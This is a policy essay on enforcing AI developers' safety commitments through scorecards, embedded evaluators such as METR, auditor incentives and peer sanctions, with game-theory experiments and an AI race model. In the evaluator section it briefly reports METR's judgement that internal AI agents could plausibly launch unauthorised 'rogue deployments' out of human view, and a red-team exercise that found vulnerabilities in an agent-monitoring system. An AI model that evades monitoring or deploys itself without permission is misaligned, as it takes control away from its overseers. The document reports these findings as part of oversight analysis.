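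Two other studies compare companies with promises they made to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, 11 companies scored zero. Their security may have been better than that score suggests, because the researchers could give points only for what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail.

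At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or specified the level of capability at which they would pause development. These gaps make it harder to accuse a developer of breaking its word. The low scores are partly due to a demanding standard, though. The researchers calculated that a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still score only 52%.

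All four scorecards measure a firm's documents much better than its conduct. If A published an excellent framework and then secretly skipped a test, its scores would probably not change. The scorecards are more useful for identifying firms that have promised or disclosed little. Customers can then ask those firms for more.

### Letting evaluators inside

Outsiders need access to check an AI developer's conduct. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission,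 but could not have made them highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without the public finding out, any time before it approved the use of its information. If METR had discovered that a company had skipped a test, the company could have withdrawn in this way.

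METR disclosed how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which customers need if they want to punish the worst developer.

Embedded evaluators would have standing access instead of access for one exercise. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to them that month, when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged that his company would match the commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

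Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

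On paper, then, METR could report that Anthropic had skipped a test. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies choose their own evaluators, although Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

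The closest thing to embedded evaluation at OpenAI that METR has published is a shorter project. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A three-week exercise may reveal a lot about one safeguard, but a company could run it in a quiet month and still skip a test the month after.

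METR's first large assessments after the September commitments show how redaction rights can limit public scrutiny. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing but can't check much of the reasoning.

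ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing fact could give the same reason. McCandlish also said that the assessment began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and is separate from it, so it isn't yet evidence of how that commitment works.

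Access nevertheless let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reaching that judgement from the public report alone would have been much harder.

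The terms can differ even between reviews of the same company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under an older agreement that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions. Even an unused veto can matter, because the evaluator knows about it while writing. It helps if the evaluator can assess what the company has removed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them.

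### Tests run for show, and auditors who look away

A developer can also keep its promise by running a test that is unlikely to find anything. It can give the model too few tools or too little time, or use questions it has already trained the model on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether developers have taught their models to game existing benchmarks. Outsiders will struggle to identify a bad test if experts can't agree on what a good one looks like.

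An independent auditor could identify some of these tests, but may have reasons not to. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Some plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

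Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show whether payment, random assignment or repeated measurement mattered most. The regulator could also fine or close the plants, so the experiment doesn't show that honest audits would reduce pollution without a legal threat.

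METR avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat. It accepts no payment from developers and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But its evaluations depend on access and free model use that developers provide and can refuse next time, so a developer may be able to get a lenient audit without paying for it.

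*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a model to show why paying auditors only for the violations they find could fail. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools, which lowers its payoff by 1. AI companies see this decision before they choose whether to develop safely. In the cases where auditing matters most, they behave safely only if the auditor has invested, so an auditor that invests finds no violations and earns nothing to offset the investment.

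If a government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a good auditor deters the companies, so it catches nobody and earns −1. A bad auditor also catches nobody, because it can't detect anything, but earns 0. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the auditor fails to catch an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor keeps the money because the companies it audits are safe, and it earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 after subtracting its investment of 1. A bad auditor loses the payment and earns 0. Any payment above 1 therefore makes investing worthwhile.

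The scheme is less effective when companies are unsafe regardless of who audits them. A good auditor in the model catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and keeps its payment only 36% of the time, so it earns 0.36 × 1.2 − 1, or about −0.57, and would do better by not investing. The benefits also weaken when the model has 10 AI companies instead of 50, which is a concern because so few companies develop the most advanced AI.

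In the model, the government always learns when an auditor has missed a violation, which is doubtful for skipped safety tests. If only a quarter of missed violations were discovered, a bad auditor would keep three-quarters of its payments on average, and the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1 to make good auditing worthwhile. If they were discovered only through accidents, the harm lag would return, this time for the auditor. Repeating a random sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would find mistakes much sooner.

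The model also assumes that audits are mandatory and publicly funded. An industry fund or a group of large customers might pay the auditors instead, but without a government to require audits, a developer could refuse to let them in.

### Whether publicity changes conduct

Accurate information helps here only if firms change their behaviour when it becomes public. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened near workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff and near those with penalties just below it. The two groups had committed similar violations, so any later differences were probably due to the publicity.

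After OSHA issued a press release naming an offender, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. This is strong evidence that naming one offender can deter others. If the effect carried over to AI, a developer might start running its safety tests after seeing another exposed for skipping one.

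But OSHA names an employer only after an inspector has verified the violation and the agency has proposed a fine. The press release adds publicity to a legal penalty, and neighbouring employers know that an inspector could visit them too. A journalist's story about a skipped test lacks that authority, and there may be no inspector who could visit B.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a closer match, because they work mainly by informing customers. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display them in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue came to depend more on hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

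The last of these findings has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and found the same apparent improvement in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit the region before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Without the health result, it is harder to tell whether inspection scores rose because restaurants became cleaner or because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. Developers' test results could also improve without any gain in safety if sales came to depend on them.

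### When the accusation is wrong

A check that finds most skipped tests can still flag many honest firms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 firms skip a test, and a check flags 80% of them but also 10% of the firms that ran the test. It then flags 80 guilty firms and 90 innocent ones, so only 47% of the flagged firms skipped the test.

Two changes to the example have large effects. In the first, people accuse a firm only if a second check also flags it, and the two checks' errors are independent. In the second, there is a single check, but only 2% of firms skip the test.

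| | Guilty firms accused | Innocent firms accused | Share of accused that skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 10% skip | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two checks, 10% skip | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| One check, 2% skip | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The bottom row shows a problem for any system that reduces skipped tests. As fewer firms skip tests, a larger share of accusations are false, and people may stop believing them.

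False alarms also weaken deterrence directly. With one check, skipping the test raises A's chance of punishment from 10% to 80%, and only this 70-point increase deters A from skipping. If A would lose 40 from the sanction, and the sanction comes at once, skipping adds 28 to A's expected loss. But A expects to lose 4 even if it runs the test, which is as much as it would gain by skipping one in the earlier example. A might avoid this loss by promising fewer tests or publishing less, so a careless system of accusations could leave outsiders knowing less than before.

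The second check cuts false accusations tenfold and lowers the added loss only from 28 to about 25. If the check takes a quarter to complete, delay and decay reduce the loss further to about 20, which is still five times A's gain. In practice the errors may not be independent, since two journalists who rely on the same mistaken employee will both be wrong.

Giving A a few days to respond could work better. A firm that ran the test should have dated records it can show an evaluator without publishing them, while a firm that skipped it would have to forge those records.

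## Getting rivals to bear the cost of punishing

Suppose a leaked email shows that Firm A skipped its test, and A can't produce records to prove otherwise. Its rivals understand test reports better than most customers do, and they can criticise A, exclude it from joint research or stop sharing information with it. But each of these sanctions also hurts the rival that imposes it. A firm that stops sending A its security findings will probably stop receiving A's, and a firm that criticises A invites questions about its own tests. Each rival, like A's customers, would therefore prefer someone else to punish A. This is second-order free riding, because the rivals free ride on each other's willingness to punish A for free riding on other firms' tests.

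### The problem in numbers

Economists study this with the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 units and choose how many to put into a common project. Each unit contributed pays 0.4 units to every player, including the contributor, so the group gets 1.6 units but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Here the players are firms A, B, C and D, and contributing stands for running safety tests.

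If every firm contributes all 20 of its units, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If A keeps its 20 units, it earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24. Suppose the firms can then punish each other, and each unit spent on punishment reduces the target's earnings by 3. Spending four units is enough to cancel A's gain of 12.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
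| A keeps its 20 units | 44 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| B alone punishes A | 32 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| B, C and D share the cost | 32 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

If B punishes alone, it ends up with less than anyone else, including A. If the game ends there, B has wasted its 4 units.

If there is another round, punishing may be worthwhile. Suppose that being punished by one firm persuades A to contribute in the next round. B then earns 32 in that round instead of 24, so it has spent 4 to gain 8. But B would rather let C or D spend the 4, since it gains the 8 either way. If the three firms decide without consulting each other, there is an equilibrium in which each punishes with a probability of 29%, leaving a 35% chance that nobody does. With ten potential punishers instead of three, the chance that nobody punishes rises to 46%, because each firm relies more on the others.

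Getting rivals to punish is easier because AI has few leading developers. It would be easier still if they agreed in advance which of them punishes first, or delegated punishment to an organisation.

### Whether people punish at all

The best-known experiment on this comes from Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2000. In the experiment, 112 students played the game above for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth, and further points cost the punisher progressively more. The computer shuffled the order of the contributions it displayed, so players couldn't recognise each other from one round to the next.

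The students punished often, and contributions rose sharply, even though players who care only about money shouldn't punish at all. Such players have no reason to punish in the tenth and last round, when it can no longer change anyone's behaviour, so they have no reason to in the ninth either, and so on back to the first.

| | Average without punishment | Average with punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
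|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The second row is more surprising, because a student who punished someone in these sessions would almost certainly not meet that person again, so any improvement would benefit strangers.

Fehr and Gächter think the students punished out of anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a player who had contributed 2 units when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. Their median anger rating was 6 out of 7. When the rest had contributed between 3 and 7, it was 4. This supports the earlier suggestion that nobody singles out a firm for doing what every firm does.

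In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Groups that stayed together were better off with punishment from the fourth round, and by the last round they earned about 20% more. Groups whose members changed every round needed nine rounds to be better off with punishment.

*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested whether punishment raises earnings over a longer period. They put 207 people into groups of three. Some groups played 10 rounds and others 50, and everyone knew the number in advance. Each unit contributed paid 0.5 units to every player, and each unit of punishment cost the target 3. Over 10 rounds, the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 units but lowered earnings by 4.7 units per round. Over 50 rounds, it raised contributions by 9.6 units and earnings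 by about 3.

In the first ten rounds, players in the long games contributed more and punished less than players who knew their game would end after ten. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a statement from the researchers' university, Nottingham, explains that when many rounds remained, the possibility of a sanction was usually enough to keep players contributing. But earnings collapsed in the fiftieth round.

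For AI developers, the length of the relationship matters more than the number of tests. If the developers expect to compete for many years, they can make up for the losses from some early disputes. If they expect one of them to win the race soon, their situation is closer to the ten-round game, in which the groups would have done better without punishment.

### When players punish the wrong people

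People can punish others without a good reason. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-player game with the same payoffs as in the example above. In some cities, players punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In others, they were just as harsh on people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment.

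The table shows average contributions, out of 20, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). One likely reason is that contributing more didn't protect players from punishment, so free riders had little incentive to change.

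Revenge explains part of this. Players punished contributors more after being punished themselves in the previous round. They didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was someone who had contributed a lot.

Players may also punish to get ahead of others, a motive that matters more for companies. A player who spends 1 unit to take 3 from someone else gains 2 units on that person. If the player wants to finish first, it makes no difference whether the target deserved it. Firms in a race care a great deal about their relative position, so a developer might accuse a rival even if that rival tests properly.

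Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal sanctions and effective courts complement each other. If this carries over to AI, peer sanctions would work best where developers also face credible regulation, and so where peer sanctions are least needed. But the finding is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it is only weak evidence about an industry.

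### When the target hits back

In most of these experiments, punished players couldn't retaliate directly. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could retaliate by punishing those players. When groups changed every round, players contributed an average of 3.59 units without punishment and 3.77 with punishment and retaliation. In a control session without retaliation, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 to 10.4.

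Players retaliated against about a quarter of the 136 punishments. More than half of these retaliations used exactly as many points as the original punishment. Retaliation was harmful mainly because it discouraged people from punishing, which left free riders almost unopposed. In the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikiforakis reports that groups whose members could punish and retaliate ended up with less money than groups that couldn't punish.

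In the four-firm example, B spends 4 units on punishing A and gains 8 if A contributes in the next round. Suppose there is a 25% chance that A retaliates by spending 4 units, which would cost B 12. The expected cost of retaliation is 3, so punishing A costs B 7 in total and is still slightly worthwhile. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, the total rises to 10 and B does better not to punish.

Unequal power has the same effect. If A is large enough that B loses 6 instead of 3 for each unit A spends on retaliation, a 25% chance of retaliation is enough to bring B's total cost to 10. A small developer may therefore never challenge a large one, especially if it also depends on the large one for computing power or customers. The firms best able to punish A are other large developers, which may have as much to hide.

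Communication seems to help. In a similar game where players kept fixed identities, Andrighetto and colleagues found that contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. AI developers know who their rivals are and can talk to them, so B could privately tell A what evidence it has and what would settle the matter. That might make A less likely to retaliate. The worry about long relationships remains, though. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players have more ways to punish each other.

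### When the record is wrong

A rival may also punish A because of a mistake. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011), a version of an article from 2012, 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three. They could contribute all or none of their 20 units. In half of the treatments, the computer recorded a contribution as "no contribution" 10% of the time. Players knew this but couldn't tell which of the other players' records were wrong. The check in the earlier example had the same false alarm rate, flagging 10% of the firms that had run their tests.

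Some groups couldn't punish. In others, each unit of punishment cost the target either 3, up to a limit, or 6, with no limit. The table gives averages per round, and earnings are net of the costs of punishing and being punished.

| Loss to target per unit | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, 10% errors | Earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
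| 3 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When records were accurate, stronger punishment led to higher earnings. When records contained errors, weaker punishment more than doubled contributions but left groups poorer than groups that could not punish. That loss is clear in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in a simpler test that compares group averages, so its size is uncertain. Stronger punishment with the same errors produced about the same earnings as no punishment, because the extra contributions roughly offset the damage from punishing.

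The errors mattered partly because players who were punished despite contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was smaller when they could see that their record was wrong, perhaps because they understood why the others had punished them. A developer that has run its tests may likewise react less badly to being accused of skipping them if its rivals show it their evidence.

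The experiment gives developers a better reason to check the evidence before punishing than to punish harder. The table shows the players' earnings, and the players all faced the same small risk of a false record. Unlike firms, they couldn't avoid that risk by leaving or publishing less.

### How punishing can pay

Threatening to punish firms that don't punish a developer for skipping safety testing recreates the same problem, because someone has to bear the cost of that punishment too. Rewards may work better. If other firms treat a rival better because it punished the developer, the rival can recover some or all of its costs.

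This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which a player helps someone because of how that person has treated others. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two players never meet again. Each player needs to know only the other's record.

Suppose that a firm loses 1 by sharing a security finding and the firm that receives it gains 3. If B loses 4 by punishing A, C and D could each respond by sharing a finding with B that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. B gains 6 from the findings and ends up 2 ahead, while C and D lose 1 each. C and D still have a reason to free ride, but each saves only 1 by withholding its finding, compared with the 4 a firm saves by not punishing A on its own.

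Firms can also share findings only with developers that do their safety testing. Each firm that refuses to share with A lowers A's payoff by 3 and raises its own by 1, whereas ordinary punishment lowers the punisher's payoff. In practice the firm may gain less than 1, or even lose, because A will probably stop sharing too.

*Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) models two responses to players with a bad reputation. Under one rule, players help those with a good reputation and refuse to help those with a bad one. Under the other, they give up some of their own payoff to punish those with a bad reputation. Costly punishment gives the better result only within a narrow range of conditions, which is a reason for rivals to try withholding help first.

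In a 2006 experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski, players could punish each other after a public goods game, and in some rounds could also decide whether to help others whose contributions they had seen. When players could withhold help, they used costly punishment much less, keeping it mainly for the worst free riders, whom they punished more severely than before. Given the choice, players came to prefer having both options to only being able to withhold help. For AI developers, this suggests withholding help for ordinary lapses and reserving expensive sanctions for the worst ones.

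Indirect reciprocity depends on good information about motives as well as actions. If C sees only that B has stopped cooperating with A, it can't tell whether B is enforcing a rule or trying to damage a competitor. B's reputation might then suffer for enforcing the rule, when it should have improved. A public record of A's failure to test, dated before B's response, would make the two motives easier to distinguish.

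Some evidence suggests that people reward punishers. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) cites an experiment in which players divided money and could reject an unfair offer, leaving both sides with nothing. Those who rejected low offers in front of observers were more likely to receive higher offers later. The paper also cites evidence that people punish more when somebody is watching.

People don't punish only to be repaid. In *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2008), students paid to punish other players even though nobody would see the punishment until the session ended. Fudenberg and Pathak take this as support for the view that people enjoy punishing. A company's managers may enjoy it too, but they have to justify the cost to a board, so a firm will probably rely more on being repaid than a student does.

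### Announcing the threat in advance

If the threat of punishment is enough, nobody has to bear the burden of carrying it out. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions to the shared pool jumped in the first round in which players could punish, before anyone had done so. A developer might get a similar effect by announcing that it will stop sharing security findings with any rival that releases a model without running the tests it promised.

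Cimpeanu and Han model players who advertise that they have punished defectors. In one of their examples, two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the defector's by 3, and advertising the punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by another 1. Some defectors ignore the advertisement, while others respond by cooperating with that punisher.

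A punisher who meets a stubborn defector earns −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, and the defector earns 2 − 3 = −1. If the defector heeds the warning, both earn 1. If a share *x* of the population is stubborn and everyone else cooperates with the punisher, the punisher earns 1 − 4*x* on average, which is positive only if fewer than a quarter of the players are stubborn. A defector always does better by heeding the warning than by ignoring it, so threats can spread cooperation, provided that the punishers don't give up first.

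These formulas assume an infinitely large population, so the loss from punishing the first offender has a negligible effect on the average. An AI developer has perhaps five important rivals, and punishing one to convince the others would sacrifice a fifth of those relationships. A written promise to punish would sacrifice less, but rivals may not believe it if the firm has never carried out a threat.

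A public threat gives B a further reason to act, because B's own reputation suffers if A skips a test and B does nothing. B also looks less opportunistic when it carries out the threat, because it stated the rule before it knew which rival would break it.

### From students to AI developers

Several differences between the students and AI developers favour peer sanctions among developers. The students were anonymous, and most of the experiments were designed to stop them from building reputations. Developers know each other, keep records for years and can reward a firm that punishes. They can also investigate before acting, while a student has to decide within a few minutes. Because there are few developers, each has less reason to hope that another will act.

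Rivals' incentives are less encouraging. A student who punishes a free rider usually has no other reason to harm that person, but B may gain A's customers. In the four-firm example, B pays 4 to impose a loss of 12 on A. If B captures a quarter of that loss, it recovers 3, so punishing costs it only 1. This helps overcome second-order free riding. But if B captures more than a third, it profits from accusing A whether or not A skipped the test.

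Outsiders should consider what the accuser stands to gain. A firm that loses a useful research partner by punishing the accused developer is more credible than one that responds by advertising its own model. Rivals' accusations are probably most useful as a reason for an independent evaluator to inspect the developer's records, since the evaluator doesn't gain customers from what it finds.

Who suffers from the omission also matters. When A free rides in the public goods game, each of the other players loses 8 in the same round, so they have their own grievance and know exactly how large it is. A skipped safety test, by contrast, mostly endangers people outside the industry. When A alone skips the test in the two-firm game, B loses 4, of which 3 comes from lost customers. B might therefore be angrier about A's early launch than about the missing test, and might respond by launching early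 itself.

Rivals may also have to decide whether to punish before any harm is visible, but players don't necessarily need to see harm to punish. Ambrus and Greiner told their students what they had earned only at the end of the experiment, and the students punished on the basis of the contribution records. This is encouraging for a system that punishes developers for skipping safety tests instead of waiting for an accident.

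But the students knew how contributions turned into money, so they could work out what a free rider had cost them. Developers have no such formula for the harm from a skipped test, and whether an accident follows is largely luck. Ambrus and Greiner cite an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth in which random variation in payoffs made it much harder for players to learn to cooperate, even though they could see all of each other's past actions. Rivals that have seen the test skipped several times without an accident may likewise conclude that it isn't worth defending, and that A isn't worth punishing.

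## Choosing sanctions for firms in a race

A free rider in the punishment experiments gained a few units each round, and the other players could cancel that gain in the same round. A developer in a race may have much more to gain. If the first firm to reach some decisive technology wins a prize far larger than its current revenue, a firm that skips safety tests can put up with criticism and lost orders until it wins. Skipping tests also speeds up its work, so rivals have less time to punish it.

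*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple model of a race between AI developers. These researchers and others have since used the model to compare punishments, rewards and pledges.

### The race and its three zones

Two firms each need *W* steps to reach a prize, *B*. In each round, a safe firm pays a cost *c* for precautions, which here are safety tests, and advances one step. An unsafe firm skips the tests, pays nothing and advances *s* > 1 steps. The firms also share a benefit of *b* per round from selling their current products, and the faster firm gets the larger share. The first firm to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they finish together. A firm that was unsafe throughout has a probability *p*ᵣ of causing a disaster and losing everything.

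Han and colleagues often use *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, which makes the prize worth 100 per round, compared with 4 for current sales. Two safe firms finish together after 100 rounds. An unsafe firm finishes after 67 and wins the whole prize if its rival is safe. The table shows average payoffs per round when *p*ᵣ is 0.6, with A's payoff first.

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
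|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 61 |
| **A is unsafe** | 61, 0.6 | 30.8, 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again, but now a firm that tests alone loses almost everything.

The dilemma depends on *p*ᵣ. If the prize is large enough to ignore current sales, two unsafe firms each earn *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) times as much as two safe ones. Both therefore do better by being safe if

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*.

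That doesn't mean that they will be safe. Firms in the model copy whichever strategy has been earning more, as in other evolutionary game theory. In a large population, safety tends to spread if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe firm gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe firm gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, but sooner and with a risk of losing it. Safety spreads if 1/2 > *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ)(1 + 1/2), which means

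*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78.

| Probability of disaster | Better for the two firms | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Skipping tests | Skipping tests |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Testing | Skipping tests |
| Above 0.78 | Testing | Testing |

Sanctions are useful in the middle zone. Above about 0.67, a firm that is sure its rival will test would want to test too, so reassurance might be enough. Below that, someone has to make skipping tests less profitable.

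These boundaries count only the firms' own payoffs, which is a serious limitation for safety tests. If outsiders lose nine times as much as the unsafe firm in a disaster, skipping tests is harmful overall once *p*ᵣ exceeds about 0.03. But the firms earn more if everyone skips tests whenever *p*ᵣ is below 0.33. Between those two values, they have no shared interest in punishing anyone, so pressure has to come from outside the industry.

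### Why copying and lost sales are too weak

B could respond by copying A's last move. In the model, a copying firm is safe in the first round, falls half a step behind an unsafe rival, and then moves at the same speed, so it never catches up and A still wins the whole prize. With *p*ᵣ = 0.6, copying lowers A's payoff only from 61.0 to 60.8 per round. Han and colleagues found that adding this strategy left both boundaries unchanged.

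The result depends on A skipping tests in every round. If A skips only once, B can catch up by skipping once in reply. The result also depends on a lead of half a step in a hundred winning everything. AI developers a few weeks apart may well share the market, which would make copying more effective.

Customers have a similar problem. When A alone skips testing, its current sales bring in 2.4 per round. If every customer left, A would still expect 60 per round from the prize, more than the 51 it would earn by testing. A later paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, reports that its results hold even if unsafe firms are sometimes caught and lose that round's payoff, since speed is what matters in a short race.

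Lost sales matter more in a long race. If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Suppose customers catch A skipping tests half the time and then refuse to buy, and *p*ᵣ is 0.2. If only A skips testing, it earns about 0.97 per round, slightly less than the 1.0 it would earn if both firms tested. So whether a boycott deters A may depend on how close A thinks the prize is.

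### Slowing the violator down

A rival could instead try to make A slower. In the 2020 paper, a punishing firm is always safe. If its rival was unsafe in the last round, it reduces the rival's speed, but this also reduces its own. Suppose both firms lose *d*. A moves *s* steps in the first round and *s* − *d* in each later one, so it finishes after

*r* = (*W* − *d*)/(*s* − *d*)

rounds. A still wins, because it was faster to begin with and both firms slowed down equally. But it waits longer for the prize, which is now worth *B*/*r* per round instead of *sB*/*W*. For a large prize, punishing does better than skipping if

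*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*ᵣ) × [*B*/*r* + *sB*/(2*W*)].

The left side is what a punisher earns against another punisher, since it wins nothing from an unsafe firm. The right side adds what an unsafe firm earns against a punisher to what it earns against another unsafe firm. Rearranging gives

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

With *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *d* = 0.75, A needs about 132 rounds. The upper boundary of the dilemma zone falls from 0.78 to about 0.67 (1 − 1/3.01). The table applies the formula to other slowdowns.

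| Slowdown for both firms | Punisher's speed | Violator's speed | Rounds until the violator wins | Upper boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 132 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
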